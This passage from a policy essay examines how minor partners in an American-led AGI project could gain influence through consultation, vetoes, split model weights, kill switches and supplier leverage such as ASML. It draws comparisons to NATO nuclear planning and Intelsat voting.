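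The split would protect a stored model better than one in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to train or run it, so once the founders had unlocked the model, whoever controlled the machines could try to copy it. Specially secured chips might prevent this. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible.

Taken together, the design would give the minor partners the following:

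| Part of the design | One minor partner alone | Several acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Consultation | Consultation |
| Major decisions, with the founders' rule | Consultation | Veto, if four founders refuse |
| Major decisions, under the draft treaty | Usually consultation | Veto only if they can keep the United States below two-thirds |
| Kill switches | Veto, if one leader may act alone | Veto, unless the United States must agree |
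| Split weights | No veto | Veto for four founders; six could unlock the model |

### How Intelsat voted

MacAskill based much of his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat made decisions.

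Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but a cap on the newcomers' votes kept it from falling below 50.5 per cent.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so some Europeans had to agree. But for some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days, and the three non-European allies could then supply all of it. The Europeans could therefore collectively block some important decisions but only delay others.

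When Intelsat began, opponents needed more than 27.4 of the 39.9 points not held by the United States, or about 69 per cent, to block an important decision. In MacAskill's design, if all shares carried votes, opponents would need at least 33.3 of the 48 points not held by the United States, also about 69 per cent. His threshold would therefore give the other voters as a group about as much blocking power as they had in Intelsat. The founders' rule and the physical checks go further than anything in Intelsat's voting rules.

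Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously. This may mean that the Americans took their partners' wishes into account, or that the partners saw little point in opposing a member with 60 per cent of the votes. COMSAT, an American company, managed Intelsat day to day for the first 15 years.

Regardless of their voting power, Intelsat's members also had free access to its inventions and technical data and could own the ground stations in their countries. An AGI project might share less. A comment on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes giving founders encrypted chunks of the weights instead of the whole model, to limit the spread of the technology. Splitting the weights would give minor partners a veto, but it would also keep any one of them from using the model independently.

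The partners' position improved with time. The Europeans had accepted the 1964 rules partly because these were temporary, and everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

MacAskill's draft treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing. Partners in an AGI project might have to renegotiate just after the American-led side had gained its greatest advantage, whereas Intelsat's partners did so when they were catching up.

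### Shares, partnerships and treaties

The open global investment model, a proposal from 2025, would leave AGI development to one or more companies and let investors worldwide buy shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for each country. The government of the company's home country, probably the United States, would be the main overseer, so this is not a joint project in the full sense. That government could stop the company from selling a product or even from developing more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company.

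Owning shares would not necessarily give a foreign government much say. In one illustration of the model, some shares carry one vote each, others 10 and others 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 per cent would have about 91 per cent of the votes. A few founders might therefore outvote a government with a fifth of all the shares. The government could still ban the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centres there. Such a ban would be a veto over use on its own territory, much like the veto several NATO hosts wanted over the use of nuclear weapons.

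*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train the most advanced models in partnership. Belfield sees access to advanced chips as a key reason to join. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment gradually and later absorb the remaining projects. Because they would pay in stages, a dissatisfied ally could withhold money, but this would stop the project only if the United States could not or would not cover the shortfall.

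A group of countries could also leave the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mid-sized powers pool their computing, researchers and data to build advanced models under "collective governance", with guaranteed access for members. None of them would depend on Washington's vote. But they would start far behind, since by the blueprint's figures the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the European Union about 5 per cent. The blueprint argues that clever choices about what to build could make up for much of this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more sceptical about money, because five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI, and no coalition of middle powers could spend nearly as much.

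The closest parallel to the Nuclear Planning Group is in a proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence rather than a project to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the United States and China on an executive council. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. If both agreed, they could invite other countries to take part in debates and give them sensitive information for that purpose, but those countries would have no veto.

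Under some treaties, a smaller country might have more power by staying out of a joint AGI project than by joining it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a freeze on advanced AI that would end once a global development project existed. If the treaty required the project to include a particular state, that state could help keep the freeze in force by refusing to join.

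## Whether the NATO terms would satisfy partners in an AGI project

NATO's junior allies mostly came to accept consultation without a veto. It would follow that minor partners in an American-led AGI project would accept it too if the two cases were alike in six ways:

1. Partners fear that the leading country will do too little as well as too much, so they do not want every member to have a veto.
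2. The important decisions are rare and visible, so members can agree on a policy beforehand.
3. Partners hold something the leading country needs.
4. The leading country fears that partners it excludes will build AGI themselves.
5. Its advantage does not grow until it can do without partners.
6. Partners can tell whether it is listening to them.

Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, so these premises are an inference from NATO's history and not part of that plan.

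Partners might also sign even if most of the premises were false, because staying out looked worse. MacAskill's plan for Forethought assumes that countries outside an American project would have little control over AGI and get few of its benefits, and might lose all their power. A partner's signature would therefore be no better evidence of satisfaction than West Germany's was.

### Doing too much and doing too little

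Like NATO's junior allies, a minor partner in an AGI project might fear both that the United States would release a dangerous system and that it would keep a useful one to itself. The second fear already has some basis. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, unveiled its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that this model and an intervention by the White House are turning access to the most advanced AI into a question of sovereignty.

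The premise holds to the extent that a veto would not help a partner get access, and other partners' vetoes could make access harder. If New Zealand vetoed the deployment of a system, the Netherlands could not use it.

The argument against vetoes is less convincing for training. Additional vetoes would have weakened NATO's deterrence, but an AGI project would not have to convince an enemy of anything. A partner that mainly feared losing control of a new system might be glad if several governments could stop its training.

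Whether partners would want vetoes over training probably depends on how large the American lead is. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a developer has less room to pause for safety work when competitors are close behind. If China were only a few months behind, partners that wanted the United States to stay ahead would have reason to worry about vetoes, as Europeans did about requiring unanimity in NATO.

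Partners that worry about access need a separate promise of it. Forethought's draft treaty would let members buy advanced chips but would give them access only to models the project has chosen to open to outside users, and they could not outvote the United States to obtain others. A Forethought post on middle powers (countries with some economic and military weight, but far less than the United States or China) recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Those terms would ease the fear of exclusion more than a seat on a committee would.

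### A stream of decisions

The NPG could spend years on guidelines for first use because the allies hoped never to need them. An AGI project would constantly have to decide what to train, which safeguards to require and who could use the results. Partners might not notice some of these decisions, because the United States could train a model and use it for its own research without anyone abroad finding out, whereas everyone would know about a nuclear strike.

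Bostrom compares AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their judgement because nobody could write rules for every situation. He argues that the faster AI advances, the more the outcome will depend on the competence and values of the few people in key positions. He concludes that effective oversight may require unusually close ties between the company and the government. He means the host government, and a minor partner would be further from the decisions.

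In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill imagines American leaders who think algorithms could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. At a steady rate, that would be a tenfold improvement about every 73 days. If partners took 60 days to agree on an answer, the project's algorithms would by then be between six and seven times as efficient. MacAskill offers the figure as an illustration, not a forecast, and thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did. If that expectation proved right, consultation would have a much better chance of keeping up.

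Partners could also limit their say to a few decisions, as in Forethought's plan. Governments could debate well in advance which values developers may train into a system and when to release its weights.

Another possibility is to act first and seek consent later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting a technical body change some rules quickly, subject to later approval by the executive council, where every member has a veto. This works for decisions the council can reverse, such as a new limit on training, but not for releasing a model's weights, because nobody could recall the copies.

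The second premise is therefore true of only a few large decisions. For most others, partners would have to trust the leading country or have their own people close enough to watch.

### What the Dutch got for their machines

Washington listened to NATO's hosts partly because it needed their territory, launchers and troops. The nearest equivalent in AI may be ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print circuits on the most advanced chips.

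Chatham House recommends that middle powers seek influence by dominating one part of the AI supply chain, as ASML does with its chipmaking machines. MacAskill suggests in a note for Forethought that partners could threaten to withhold such machines from the United States or sell them to China instead.

The Dutch have found it hard to use ASML to gain influence. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials to examine negotiations between 2022 and 2024 over ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, to China. The Netherlands restricted the most advanced of these machines in June 2023. That October the United States extended its controls to less advanced ones, even though a Dutch company made them in the Netherlands. The Dutch adopted matching rules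 in September 2024.

Washington held off imposing its rules mainly because President Biden's administration wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only under three conditions:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies.
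- Losing the supply would cost the leading power more than the middle power.
- The middle power could withstand retaliation for long enough.

ASML clearly meets only the first condition. It makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and relies on American-designed chips. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, it would badly damage the country's most important technology company, and Washington could retaliate through trade, finance or defence.

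The Dutch faced a similar problem in 2026. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April, would restrict sales of more DUV machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. According to Senator Ricketts's office (2026), allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching the American controls. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply the American controls to foreign equipment that uses American technology. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives the deadline as eight months. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

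*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called measures of this kind "unacceptable between partners". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains that the Netherlands and Japan also faced a practical difficulty, because both would need to do onerous legislative work before they could agree to common DUV controls.

The Dutch did find support in Europe. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls among allies had to be agreed and not imposed, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. European ministers also discussed the need for a common response if Congress passed the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at a summit in mid-December. As of early December, Congress had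 not decided whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation. If Congress dropped or softened the bill because of European pressure, that would count against Dylan's conclusion.

Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that the Netherlands had meanwhile joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, though it still objected to the bill. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative as a non-binding declaration of intent. Membership evidently did not give the Dutch a say over American export rules.

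West Germany had more leverage in 1989 than the Netherlands has through ASML, because Washington could not station the Lance replacement in West Germany against its will. American law can apply to ASML's product abroad because it contains American technology. Data centres in partner countries would be more like NATO bases, since the host government could close them. But the United States could build others at home, where Forethought expects electricity to be cheaper than in most founding countries. Partners could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects, although the best researchers might then emigrate.

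Several suppliers acting together would be harder to coerce. EUV machines need lasers from Trumpf and mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies, so Germany and the Netherlands could act jointly. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat to strengthen their position, but according to Forethought, the Americans insisted on bringing in Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. The third premise is plausible for a coalition of suppliers, doubtful for the Netherlands alone, and seems very unlikely to hold for New Zealand.

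### The threat to build a rival

The United States gave Bonn's views extra weight because it worried about a West German bomb. Minor partners in an AGI project might gain similar influence if they could build AGI themselves. Reed reports that Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht puts the cost of a joint effort by allied democracies to build their own frontier models at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

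Brookings suggests that middle powers concentrate on AI for industry and infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched. This might make them less dependent, but good software for factories and hospitals would worry Washington less than a rival AGI would.

The Europeans considered threatening to build a competitor to Intelsat but realised their technology was not good enough. The United States wanted partners anyway because, as Forethought explains, it hoped for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or host ground stations. A leading country may therefore offer a partnership even if it does not fear a rival, but it can then offer terms that suit itself.

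Partners might worry Washington more by turning to China. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models with freely available weights are already good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American ones. MacAskill adds, in a note for Forethought, that partners' threats might not need to be very credible, because they would be asking the United States to give up rather little.

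However, members of MacAskill's project would lose part of this leverage by joining, because they would have to stop training frontier models outside it. West Germany already had Johnson's letter on selective release when it signed the NPT and gave up the right to build a bomb. Partners in an AGI project would also do well to get their terms in writing before they gave up training their own frontier models.

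### Whether the United States would go on needing partners

The United States needed allied territory to defend Europe throughout the Cold War, but it may not need ASML for that long. Forethought notes that American dependence on ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC could end if the United States developed its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to build AGI.

Faster research could bring that moment closer. If algorithms became 100,000 times as efficient, as in MacAskill's example, American companies could do with their existing chips what once would have taken 100,000 times as many. If the Netherlands then stopped every shipment, it would not slow the project much. One research note in Forethought's series considers a more extreme outcome, in which AI improves so quickly that the first AGI project becomes something like a world government.

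However, Dutch leverage might grow before it disappeared. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, and Dylan expects the company to become a major bottleneck as demand for computing rises. The Dutch government would have to use its leverage before losing it, without knowing when that would be.

To address this, another Forethought post proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is advancing quickly, then use it to make sure that any superintelligent system would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. This safeguard would be neither consultation nor a veto, and it might still protect middle powers after they had nothing left to withhold.

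To rely on the safeguard, partners would have to know what the developers had trained into the system and whether a second version existed without it. They could not learn this from meetings alone.

The fifth premise looks like the weakest of the six. NATO's history cannot show whether it is true, because the junior allies never dealt with a United States that could defend Europe without them.

### Whether partners could tell they were being heard

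NATO's members could check some results of consultation, such as whether the Americans had deployed a new missile. It was harder to tell whether something an ally said had changed the Americans' minds.

The Dutch negotiations show how easily a government could misjudge whether its partner has made a concession. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports by its own companies to China, and a senior American official called this a "down payment" towards getting allies to join in. But Dylan finds that Washington would not have adopted the controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production, so they were less of a concession than they looked. The two governments had settled the timetable beforehand, so the months between the deal of January 2023 and the Dutch controls only looked like a concession.

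The Dutch government was surprised by how many DUV machines ASML, the country's leading technology company, sold to China in 2023. A minor partner would find it much harder to learn what an American company was doing with an unreleased model.

The United States could help by sharing test results and letting partners place staff inside the company. Bostrom suggests that the host government might do something similar, but warns that espionage and theft would be hard to prevent in a jointly run project with staff from all over the world. New Zealand might get better access than the Netherlands because it already shares intelligence with the United States.

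Even with good access, partners would learn most about their influence from cases where the United States announced a decision and then changed it after they objected. They might have to wait years to see enough of these cases to judge it.

### Arguments over a binding say

Advocates of an international project disagree on whether promises would be enough. MacAskill supports giving partners a binding say on a few decisions, mainly to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. In his note for Forethought, he argues that democracies would insist on checks because each would fear the others, and that this would make a dictatorship less likely. He also hopes that a project without close competitors could pause at crucial moments, even if only for a few months at a time. But he concedes that a project with several governments would be more bureaucratic and might fall behind.

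Bostrom prefers companies with shareholders around the world to a government-owned project, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and a new international organisation would be less tested than ordinary property law. He also thinks investors in many countries would have their own reasons to protect a company from seizure.

Even so, he does not think foreign investors should have to rely on promises alone. He suggests that data centres could run only while they kept receiving signed electronic messages from a certain number of countries, which would give those countries what he calls fractional vetoes. These would be meant to stop the United States from taking over the company, but the same method could also let partners decide what it deploys.

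### Two objections to one deployment

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new system in a nine-country project. The Netherlands and New Zealand object, and the other six junior partners agree. The rules give everyone two weeks to comment.

With consultation alone, the United States would hear the Dutch and New Zealand objections and then deploy the system. The Dutch could threaten to withhold lithography machines, but the system would run on existing chips, so withholding the machines would only affect later ones. New Zealand could complain publicly or leave the project. The consultation rule could not cause a deadlock, but it would delay each deployment by two weeks, or 20 weeks a year if there were ten, one after another.

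One form of physical check would let each partner shut down only the data centres on its own soil. The Netherlands could then disconnect any it hosted, but the system would keep running elsewhere, and New Zealand might have none to disconnect.

Under Bostrom's scheme, the result would depend on how many messages the data centres needed. With eight minor partners and *N* required messages, it would take 9 − *N* partners to stop the data centres. Bostrom gives the example of requiring two-thirds of the partners to stop them, which means six of the eight, so *N* would be three. The two objectors could not stop the deployment, because six messages would still arrive. If *N* were seven, the two could stop it, and New Zealand's message would count as much as the Netherlands'. But two broken connections or cyberattacks could then also shut down the project. American officials raised much the same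 objection to a veto in NATO.

If every member had a formal veto, either country could block the system alone. The deadlock would last until the objectors gave in, Washington offered them something in return, or the project broke up.

If each of the eight minor partners had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to any deployment, the arrangements would compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Result when two partners object | Delay | Chance that partners block a deployment |
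|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation alone | Deployment goes ahead | Two weeks | None |
| Physical check that needs six partners | Deployment goes ahead | Two weeks | Less than one in a million |
| Physical check that needs two partners | Deployment stops | Until one objector gives in | About 6% |
| Formal veto for every member | Deployment stops | Until both objectors give in | About 34% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Real governments would often object for the same reasons, so several would probably object to a dangerous system at once, and the delay might then also be worth having. But with ten deployments a year, individual vetoes would stop three or four, while a rule requiring two partners to object would stop about one every two years.

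One compromise would be a temporary veto that, like some of Intelsat's voting rules, could weaken after 60 days. Any two partners could delay a deployment for that long, after which the United States could go ahead unless others joined them. NATO could not have waited that long during an invasion, but an AGI project probably could, unless it had a close rival or its systems improved as quickly as in MacAskill's example.

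New Zealand would gain more than the Netherlands from such a rule, because it has few other ways to make the United States wait. Norway was in a similar position, and it stayed in NATO without the right of approval it had asked for. New Zealand might likewise join an AGI project on the NATO terms without being satisfied with them. The Netherlands could hope for better terms, like the written consent Italy won in 1962. But Italy could refuse to provide storage sites on its territory, whereas the Dutch would have to threaten to withhold machines that depend on American technology.
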